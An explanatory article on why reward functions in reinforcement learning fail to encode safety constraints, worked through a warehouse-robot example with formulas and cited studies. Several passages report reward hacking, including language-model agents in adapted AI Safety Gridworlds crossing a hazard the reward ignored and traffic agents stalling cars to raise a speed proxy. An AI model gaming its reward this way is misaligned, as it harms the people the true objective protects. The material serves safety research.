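# How reward functions fail to encode safety constraints in reinforcement learning

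## What a reward function does and what a safety constraint asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula or program called the reward function gives the result a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use this method to train walking robots, drones and game players, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models.

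A safety constraint is a requirement that an agent must meet no matter how much reward it could gain by violating it. For example, a lift must not move with its doors open, even if moving would clear the queue faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate place for such a requirement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms mainly optimise task performance and do not guarantee safety during training or after deployment. A designer who wants a safe agent must therefore build the requirement into the reward function or add it to training in some other way.

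### States, actions and return

At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, and takes an action. For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the state might include the robot's position, its battery charge and the parcel it is carrying, and the actions might be to drive forward, turn or stop. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so that in a given state the robot turns left nine times in ten and right otherwise. Many algorithms alternate between running the current policy to estimate how well it scores and adjusting it to score higher.

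What training raises is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best one if it leads to large rewards later. Designers often apply discounting as well, which counts later rewards for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the expected discounted return of a policy π is

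J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The E stands for an average over random variation in the starting state, the policy's choices, and the environment's responses. With γ = 1, every step counts in full. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 counts as about 37 if it arrives 100 steps later, and about 13 if it arrives 200 steps later. Penalties shrink in the same way, so a harm that appears long after the action that caused it weighs less in training than one that follows immediately.

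J ranks all policies by assigning each one a number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that defining this number differently will typically change both the ranking and the best policy. Better optimisation does not fix a bad definition, because even a perfect algorithm is, in their words, "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

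### The warehouse robot

The calculations from here on use an invented example, in which a warehouse robot carries parcels from the shelves to a packing station. It can take a long route around the edge of the building or a shortcut through an aisle where people work. The shortcut is quicker and adds 4 to the return, not counting any term the designer might add for collisions. Each shortcut trip also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a person. The long route carries no risk, an unrealistic assumption that keeps the comparison simple.

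If the designer rewards deliveries and speed but leaves people out of the reward, the shortcut scores 4 more than the long route, and the agent learns to take the shortcut. The return is a sum, so a harm with no term in it, whether a scratched shelf or a broken leg, does not change the total.

Better sensors would not change this result. The robot's camera may detect people well, and the policy may use the image to steer, but training compares policies only by reward. A harm that the reward function omits can lower the return only indirectly. If a collision injures someone and bends a wheel, causing the robot to miss its next three deliveries, the return falls by the value of those deliveries, with no reduction for the injury itself.

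Knox and colleagues treat missing attributes as a standard fault in reward functions: a function that omits a desired outcome gives no credit for achieving it. For driving, the task they study, the list of candidate attributes is long: progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to quantify each of these and combine them into a single number.

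### Four kinds of safety requirement

A designer can formalize "do not hit people" as a constraint in several ways, and a policy that satisfies one version may violate another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common numerical formulations and also mentions rules written in formal logic and natural language. Four kinds are enough to understand a designer's choices.

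The simplest requirement is never to enter certain states, such as the robot never driving into the stairwell. The designer specifies a set of unsafe states, and a policy complies if it has no chance of reaching any of them. Wachi and colleagues define a more general state constraint, which keeps the expected number of visits to unsafe states at or below a threshold, with later visits discounted. A threshold of zero gives the strict rule.

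Another requirement keeps average harm within a budget. For example, the robot may dent at most two cartons per shift on average. The designer defines a cost, a number that counts harm separately from the reward, and requires the expected total cost to stay within the budget. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, attaches costs to collisions, speeding, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving the permitted area. Wachi and colleagues count the budget among the most popular formulations because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so much of the existing theory carries over. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object in *RECREG* that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur, and they consider it often inappropriate where safety is critical.

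A designer can instead limit the probability of harm, for example by requiring that the chance of the robot denting any carton during a shift stay below 5%. Mestres and colleagues note that many requirements in robotics naturally take this form, and that it is not equivalent to a budget. Suppose policy A dents exactly two cartons every shift, while policy B dents none in 99 shifts out of 100 and 200 in the remaining one. Both average two dents per shift, so both meet the budget, but only B meets the 5% limit, because it causes damage in just 1% of shifts. A warehouse manager who would accept a few dents but not a wrecked consignment would still prefer A, and neither requirement captures that preference.

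The expected number of dents is never smaller than the probability of at least one dent, so a budget of 0.05 dents per shift guarantees the 5% limit. Wachi and colleagues call this type of substitution a conservative approximation. It excludes some policies that the original limit would permit, such as Policy B, which averages two dents.

Finally, a requirement may allow or demand an action only if a condition holds or an earlier event occurred. For example, the robot may enter the aisle only when the light above it is green. *VASO* (2026), a paper on robot skills that software can check against formal rules, gives simple examples for a ground robot, which must stop at the next step if it observes people and must not drive forward at the next step if it observes an obstacle. Rules about earlier events are harder, because the present situation may not contain the relevant fact. Goodall and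 Belardinelli ran experiments on Seaquest, an Atari game about rescuing divers with a limited supply of oxygen. One of their rules requires the agent to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, but the agent's position in the water does not show how long ago it picked up the diver. Such rules also challenge the reward hypothesis, the proposal that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal.

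Applied to 1,000 trips through the shortcut, the four kinds give different verdicts on the same behaviour.

| Requirement | Version for the warehouse | Verdict on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a state | No contact with a person, ever | Fails, since every trip carries some risk |
| Average harm under a budget | At most 2 collisions per 1,000 trips on average | Passes, with an average of 1 |
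| Probability of harm under a limit | At most a 5% chance of any collision in 1,000 trips | Fails, with a chance of about 63% |
| Only if a condition holds | Enter the aisle only when it is empty | Depends on whether the robot checks the aisle first |

### The true objective and the reward that stands in for it

The warehouse owner wants prompt deliveries, uninjured staff, intact goods and many other things nobody has thought to mention. Together these make up the true objective, which is everything the designer wants, including safety, whether or not anyone has written it down. Training uses a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when an agent increases the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective.

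It is hard to establish how good a proxy is. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure the fit between a reward function and the interests of the people it affects. They report anecdotally that designers tend to train a policy, watch what it does, and consider which part of the reward might explain the behaviour they dislike. The people whose interests matter may also disagree. In driving, they include passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and the right weight for each can vary by region.

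A proxy reward can be written by hand or learned. A hand-written reward is a formula over measured properties of the situation. Other people can read it and check it for safety, so anyone who looks at the warehouse formula can see that it has no term for collisions. A learned reward function, called a reward model, is one that a program learns from human judgements or demonstrations. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. But whether the program learns a safety rule depends on the examples. If none of them shows a robot near a person, the program has little to learn the rule from, and there is no written formula where a reader could notice the gap.

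### Reward shaping

Hand-written rewards often contain hints as well as goals. Reward shaping means adding extra reward to guide learning when the real reward comes late or seldom, for example a small bonus whenever the robot gets closer to the packing station. Such bonuses can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle with a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which might be minus the distance to the station, and for each move from s to s′ adds

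F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the starting state (taking the potential at the end of the run as zero). Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) later showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent suitable initial estimates of how good each action is.

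If the shortcut is the best policy under the warehouse reward, potential-based shaping will leave it the best policy, however high a potential the designer gives to the long route. A safety term has to be able to change which policy is best, so it belongs in the reward or in a separate constraint. In practice, designers often mix shaping and safety terms. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications on autonomous driving they reviewed shaped the reward, for instance by encouraging the car to stay near the centre of its lane or not to change lanes. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping, which is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Such shaping terms are added to the same sum as the penalties for harm, and they can change whether a safe or an unsafe policy scores higher.

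### The order of the designer's decisions

The designer of the warehouse robot first has to decide what to measure, because the reward function cannot penalise a collision that it does not register. The designer then decides how much to subtract for a collision, given that the shortcut earns 4 on every trip, or whether to leave collisions out of the sum and set a separate limit on them. If the rule depends on a condition or an earlier event, the designer also has to make sure the robot's state includes it. Another concern is whether training will include enough collisions to learn from, since at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the robot can easily make several hundred trips without one. If the rule is hard to write as a formula, the designer may try to learn it from people's judgements. Finally, the designer has to check the reward function, before and after training, for behaviour that scores well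 but breaks the rule. If a check fails, the designer usually returns to an earlier decision, most often what to measure or how much to subtract.

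## Deciding what the reward must measure, and what happens when a hazard is left out

A hand-written reward function usually multiplies each measured property, or feature, by a weight and adds up the results. For one trip by the warehouse robot, the formula might be

reward = 10 × (parcels delivered) − 0.1 × (seconds taken) − w × (collisions)

The shortcut saves 40 seconds, which adds 4 to the reward. Leaving out the collision term gives exactly the same rewards as setting its weight w to 0, though the designer may think of the omission as leaving the question open. Either formula ranks a trip with fifty collisions above a collision-free trip that takes one second longer.

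Giving a hazard too little weight is a milder fault than leaving it out. With w = 1, the formula penalizes a collision as much as 10 seconds of travel, so the robot would still take the shortcut, but it would not knock someone over to save five seconds. With w = 0, it would do so to save any amount of time. The formula does not favor the dangerous route when both routes take equally long. Harm follows when the dangerous route scores even slightly better on something the formula does count.

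### How a hazard goes missing

Designers often leave a hazard out of the reward because they did not think of it. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. The robot can go wrong in too many ways to specify them all for each task. Someone also has to decide whether each possible outcome, such as running over ants, counts as harm.

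A designer may also think of a hazard that the sensors cannot detect. If the robot's only camera faces forwards, the robot can reverse into someone without the collision registering in the formula. Even if the designer sets w to 1,000, the effective weight on collisions behind the robot is still zero.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured a gap of this kind. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text for language models to play. In one puzzle, the shortest path crosses a hazardous cell. The reward subtracts points for crossing only while a supervisor is present, but a hidden safety score subtracts them every time. All four models tested took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the reward but 13.39 on the hidden score. Because the prompts did not describe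 the reward, this gap reflects harm that the reward left out rather than a strategy the models had learned from it. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the reward, the gap widened.

Finally, the hazard may never occur in the training environment. If the robot trains in an empty warehouse, a reward function with a collision penalty gives the same score on every run as one without it, so observers can't tell which one the designer wrote by watching the trained robot in that warehouse.

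Each cause needs a different fix. A review by people who work in the aisles may find hazards the designer overlooked, but a robot that cannot sense a hazard needs another sensor, such as a rear bumper that detects collisions when the robot reverses.

### Why neglected attributes get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an attribute that the reward ignores gets worse. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer's proxy reward covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

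If this process settles at some state, every unrewarded attribute has reached its floor. To see why, suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the agent could use to increase a rewarded attribute, which would raise the proxy. The state therefore did not maximize the proxy, and the agent would not have stopped there.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. The table uses these formulas, starting from an illustrative point where diversity and well-being are high.

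| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 18.81 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement started too low. After the second row it lowers true utility, which falls by 1.86 in the last step while the proxy rises by 0.14. A designer who watched only early training would conclude that the proxy worked.

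The loss in this example is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources again (the square of a negative number is positive). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem, that true utility can end up arbitrarily low, requires lower floors and a constraint under which cutting an attribute always frees resources. It also requires compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce compactness, since each extra unit of revenue adds less utility and requires giving up more of everything else.

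The assumed shared constraint pushes neglected attributes down, and how far they can fall determines how bad the outcome can get. In the warehouse, keeping clear of people takes time, so it competes with speed. The colour of the robot's casing does not compete with any other attribute, so the designer can safely leave it out. Damaging a carton loses at most the carton's value, whereas an injury can do far more harm than any number of deliveries could offset. Real attributes do not all draw on one common resource, and real agents rarely maximise their reward exactly. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised a related doubt about how well the results apply to current real-world settings, according to its 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

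One remedy in the model would apply if the agent could hold every unrewarded attribute constant, because any gain on a suitable proxy would then be a real gain. The designer could instead revise the proxy during training so that it always rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the table, that means changing the reward at the second row. Revising the proxy works only if the agent does not waste resources. If the agent might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also cites the paper among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises, which in the table would mean stopping early.

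### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of stronger optimisation in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the results with the true reward. To vary capability, they changed the parameter count of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

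In one traffic simulation, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway, and the agent controls some of the cars. The true reward is based on commuting time, but the proxy is based on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 19 highway cars travel at 30 metres per second while one car waits on the ramp. The average speed is 28.5. If the car merges and all 20 cars travel at 27, the average drops to 27. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

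The epidemic agent decided each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social-distancing rules in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Its proxy reward counted health and economic costs but omitted political cost. Agents with larger networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but they imposed restrictions earlier, when the public could see few signs of infection. Pan and colleagues regard such early restrictions as politically costly.

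In the insulin task, the proxy reward measured health risk and the true reward measured the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment still cost more overall. The proxy left out money, and a patient who cared only about health would prefer the larger network, so the case is evidence about omission in general rather than about physical danger.

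As networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, so the drop was hard to predict from smaller networks. The type of fault seems to matter. True reward fell for only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but for four of the five that measured something else or covered only part of the road network. The researchers built these proxies themselves, and nine are too few to establish a rate. One of the misweighted proxies, in Riverraid, also did cause harm when training ran for longer. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic, since a misweighted feature still restrains the agent somewhat, while a feature with zero weight does not restrain it at all.

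The failures occurred even though the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases, including for the trained agents. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also found positive correlations when it reused the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations with ordinary baseline policies. It found that keeping the states an agent visits similar to the baseline's works better than keeping its choice of actions similar.

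Pan and colleagues tried to catch bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%, one detector scored 88.1% on the epidemic proxy but 57.1% on a traffic proxy that measured speed only near the merge. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

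### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can at least account for a hazard's absence from training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses a test world called Lavaland, a grid on which a robot travels to a target. The designer expects only dirt and grass and wants the robot to stay off the grass. The designer writes a reward that works well on a training map with 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contain 5% lava. The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

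The inference rests on one assumption, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) later restated: designers tend to choose a proxy reward that produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be a candidate set of true weights and φ̃ the average feature counts, such as steps on grass, that the written reward produces in training. The probability of w given the written reward is then proportional to

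exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before the robot receives the reward, β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. The trained behaviour avoids grass, so the formula gives higher probability to weights that penalise grass. But no behaviour in training can touch lava, so the lava count is always zero and the formula always multiplies lava's weight by zero. The written reward therefore provides no information about whether lava is good, bad or harmless.

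The robot then has to plan under that uncertainty. Suppose a path across an unfamiliar surface saves 2 points, and the plausible weights for the surface are −5, 0 and +5. The weights average 0, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the path and expects to gain 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward. In the worst case, crossing the surface leaves the robot 3 points worse off than going around (2 − 5 = −3), so it goes around.

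In experiments, this method reduced the share of runs that entered lava. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each cell, with a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of these three familiar terrains. The classifier could then label lava as target, and the planner no longer had the evidence that the terrain was new.

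Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid all novelties, even beneficial ones such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the robot's candidate rewards include something close to the true one. The inference helps only with hazards that were absent from training. If people had walked through the aisle during training and the designer had forgotten to penalise collisions, the robot would use the same formula to infer that the designer approved of the resulting behaviour.

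### Penalising change

A side-effect penalty tries to cover forgotten hazards without listing them, by subtracting points for changing the environment:

reward = task reward − λ × (amount of change)

Here λ is the penalty weight. The designer must choose what to compare the present state with, and Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out a drawback of each option. Comparing it with the starting state penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Comparing it with what would have happened had the agent never acted requires simulating that history. Comparing it with what would happen if the agent stopped acting now can favour inaction at the wrong moment, as when a driver takes both hands off the wheel.

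SafeLife is a grid game in which cells live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating patterns in some places or removing them in others. Green patterns earn no points and break easily, and safety is measured by how much the agent damages them. Wainwright and Eckersley penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting state and tested each agent on 100 levels, ten times per level. The scores below show task progress and damage as fractions of the maximum possible.

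| Task | Penalty weight λ | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static level | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, static level | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Create patterns, random growth | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
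| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In static levels, a weight of 1 reduces damage a fair amount with a modest loss of performance. In levels where new cells grow at random, the agent becomes safe mostly by no longer doing its task. With a weight of 0.5 on the last task, damage to the randomly growing yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91 because agents destroyed new growth to return the board to its starting state. On a navigation task, even a weight of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage.

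Further sweeps by the software company Weights & Biases, in *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a finer search for the right penalty weight would not have solved the problem. In the task of creating patterns amid random growth, every agent scored worse than one that stood still on a combined measure of performance and safety. In the task of removing patterns, performance dropped sharply once the weight passed about 0.35, and damage fell only after that drop. *RLVP* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which training on a penalty with no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every run.

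A better measure of change can do much better. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalised changes in what the agent could still achieve, using

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Each Qᵢ estimates how well the agent could pursue an unrelated goal i after taking action a in state s, compared with doing nothing, and n is the number of such goals. The agent loses points for breaking equipment because doing so makes many possible goals unreachable, but it loses few for pushing a box that it can easily push back. In SafeLife, a single automatically generated goal was enough. On the pattern-creation task with random growth, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty.

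The penalty worked less well on the other tasks. In one, side effects fell by only a quarter, and in another the agent earned less reward than an agent without the penalty. High penalty weights again produced an agent that stopped moving. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding side effects need not lower performance in practice, contrary to what Wainwright and Eckersley suggested. A penalty cannot improve the task reward of a policy that already earns the maximum, but trained agents usually earn less than that, and the penalty may happen to help them learn.

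Designers who use these measures still have to decide what the system should sense. A penalty computed only from the positions of shelves and cartons would apply when a shelf topples, but not when someone's shoulder is bruised.

### Planning with a learned simulator

Some agents choose actions by testing plans in a world model, a simulator learned from experience. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes two faults that can cause the same accident. The simulator may correctly predict that a robot will hit someone while the reward has no penalty for collisions. Or the reward may penalise collisions while the simulator wrongly predicts an empty aisle. The first fault requires an added penalty and the second requires better predictions, so fixing one does not fix the other.

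An omission in the reward can also cause an omission in the simulator. Some world models learn to predict only what matters for reward and discard the rest to save capacity. Wang and colleagues note that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something needed to choose a safe action. If the warehouse reward does not account for people, such a simulator may stop representing them. A designer who later adds a collision penalty would then have to retrain the simulator too, because its predictions would not include the people the penalty is meant to protect.

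Gaps in the simulator's training data also cause problems, because the planner chooses whichever plan has the best predicted result. If the simulator has little data on one aisle and wrongly predicts that it is always clear, the route through that aisle looks fastest, and the planner chooses it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence from simulated tasks that planning selects for such errors, but they found few studies that trace one to harm in a deployed system.

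One proposal is to check whether a simulator's errors change safety-relevant decisions, such as which plan ranks as safest, instead of measuring its average accuracy. In the warehouse example, an engineer could compare the planner's choice of route with and without a person in the simulated aisle, but only if someone had thought to include a person in the test.

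## Choosing how heavily to penalise a violation

Once the robot can detect collisions and the reward has a term for them, the designer has to choose the penalty weight w. The shortcut gains 4 per trip and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, so its average advantage over the long route is

4 − 0.001 × w

The advantage disappears at w = 4 / 0.001 = 4,000, which is the break-even penalty. Below 4,000, a robot that maximises its return takes the shortcut on every trip, and above 4,000 it never does. In general,

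break-even penalty = gain from violating / increase in the probability of harm

If the long route had a collision risk of 1 in 5,000, the shortcut would raise that risk by only 0.0008, and the break-even penalty would be 5,000.

These numbers look high beside the 10 points for a delivery. But a designer who judges a collision to be a hundred times as bad as a missed delivery would set w to 1,000, and the robot would keep using the shortcut for an average net gain of 3 points per trip. The penalty applies on only one trip in 1,000 but has to outweigh the 4 points gained on every trip, so rarer harms need larger penalties. If mirrors in the aisle cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, the break-even penalty rises to 40,000. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the collision risk below which the shortcut still increases average reward, which is 1 in 250 for a gain of 4 and w = 1,000. Knox and colleagues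 have done this calculation for published driving rewards.

### How an adequate weight becomes too small

Suppose the designer sets w to 5,000, and the robot takes the long route. The warehouse then introduces urgent parcels, with a speed bonus that raises the gain from the shortcut to 12. The break-even penalty for those parcels is 12,000, so the robot carries them through the aisle and earns an average of 7 more per trip than it would on the long route. The collision term has not changed, and a test with ordinary parcels would not reveal the problem. The weight has to be high enough to offset the largest gain the robot will ever encounter, including gains from tasks the warehouse adds later.

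Delaying the penalty has a similar effect. Suppose a collision registers only when the injured person reports it, 200 steps after the robot has collected its gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delayed penalty counts for about 13% of its full value, so the break-even penalty rises from 4,000 to about 30,000. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would be about 4,900. An engineer who changes the discount factor to make learning faster may therefore also change which route the robot takes.

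The break-even penalty also depends on the scale of the task reward. If an engineer multiplies the delivery and time terms by 10, the shortcut gains 40 and the break-even penalty becomes 40,000. Multiplying the collision term by 10 as well would preserve the original trade-off. Without that adjustment, the change still looks harmless because it leaves the ranking of collision-free policies as it was.

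For this reason, weights do not transfer well between projects. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce published results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot penalised for the force its motors apply. In the original paper, a weight of 0.1 reduced the task reward to −0.4. In the reproduction, ten times that weight still left a reward of about 1,500. The post suggests that the training algorithm, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, weakened the penalty's effect.

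Other parts of the training method can shrink a penalty. Some methods discourage violations by multiplying the reward by (1 − δ), where δ is a probability of ending the run that rises when the robot breaks a constraint. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that this factor scales down penalties as well as rewards. At δ = 0.9, a penalty of 50 lowers the reward by only 5, and as δ approaches 1 the penalty vanishes. Penalties are therefore weakest when the robot is violating a constraint. The paper addresses this by keeping the reward positive, so that multiplying by (1 − δ) can only lower the return.

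### Why a heavy penalty can stop the robot moving

A very large weight, which these calculations seem to favour, can stop the robot from learning to drive well if it applies from the first day of training. Suppose the weight is 30,000 and the untrained robot steers so badly that it collides on 1 trip in 100, whichever route it takes. Each trip then incurs an average of 300 in collision penalties and earns 10 for the delivery. Staying parked incurs a penalty of 0.1 per second, or 30 for five minutes. Parking therefore scores better than any trip the robot can currently make, so training pushes the policy towards parking. A parked robot gathers no experience of steering, so it never learns to drive carefully on the long route, which would still score highest.

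Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed this failure in Island Navigation, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Stepping into water brings a penalty and ends the run. The agent explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit ran out. Early failures had lowered its estimates of future reward for every cell, including cells far from the water. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and reached the goal. That distance is not usually available, so they also trained a network to predict how many steps away the nearest hazard is. Adding its predictions to the agent's input improved safety during training and speed of learning on four simulated tasks.

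A robot can also stay idle because doing nothing really does earn the most reward. At weights of 10 and 100, the HalfCheetah robot in the ICLR Blogposts experiment applied no force. The penalty was on motor force, which the robot needs for any movement, so no policy could both avoid the penalty and move the robot forward. Reducing the weight is the right fix in that case, but not in the warehouse, where the robot can deliver parcels without hitting anyone.

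Large weights also make learning erratic. With w = 12,000, a skilled robot on the shortcut loses an average of 12 points per trip to collisions, but it loses all 12,000 on one trip in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. The standard deviation of the penalty is about 380 points per trip, nearly a hundred times the 4 points at stake in the choice of route. A learning algorithm that estimates the value of each route from a modest number of trips will get very different estimates from one batch to the next. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, also warns that large penalties make the updates noisier and can produce overly conservative behaviour.

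In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tried several penalty weights when training a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The drone could earn at most 1 per step for following the path, or 250 over a run. They measured the final return with a safety filter that replaced each unsafe action with the closest safe one.

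| Penalty per violating step | Final task return | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 208.3 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 199.1 | 74.5% |

Training did not converge at penalties above 1. The differences in return were small compared with the variation between runs, which was around 15 points. Even at a penalty of 1, where the reward for a step that breaks a limit can never exceed zero, the drone broke a limit on three in four training steps. That share fell to about 0.2% when the filter also corrected the drone's actions during training, along with two related changes.

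Fixed penalties sometimes work. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk fast without tilting too far. Among the methods with fixed weights, a plain penalty was the only one that kept the robot within its limits throughout learning.

### Lowering the weight, or raising it gradually

If the robot stays parked, the designer can easily get it moving by lowering the penalty weight. At w = 3,000, it may quickly learn to make fast deliveries by taking the shortcut. A demonstration of 200 trips would have no collisions about 82% of the time. The designer may not notice that they solved a learning problem by relaxing the safety rule, because the only visible change is that the robot now works.

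It is better to start with a low weight and raise it to its proper value. At w = 100, the clumsy robot loses an average of 1 per trip to collisions and earns 10 for the delivery, so trips remain worthwhile and it learns to steer. Once it rarely hits anything on the long route, the designer can raise the weight to 30,000, which makes the shortcut no longer worthwhile. The final value has to come from the break-even calculation. If the designer stops raising the weight when deliveries start to slow, the robot will probably still be using the shortcut, because deliveries slow when it gives the shortcut up.

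This approach has two drawbacks. The robot first learns to prefer the shortcut and then has to unlearn it. Early training also allows collisions, so it should take place in a simulator or an aisle with padded dummies. Algorithms can also adjust the weight automatically, usually by comparing measured harm with a stated limit.

### How experts choose reward values

Few designers seem to start from a calculation. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design reward functions. These participants came from four US research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

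Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the score, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97% of participants added something else.

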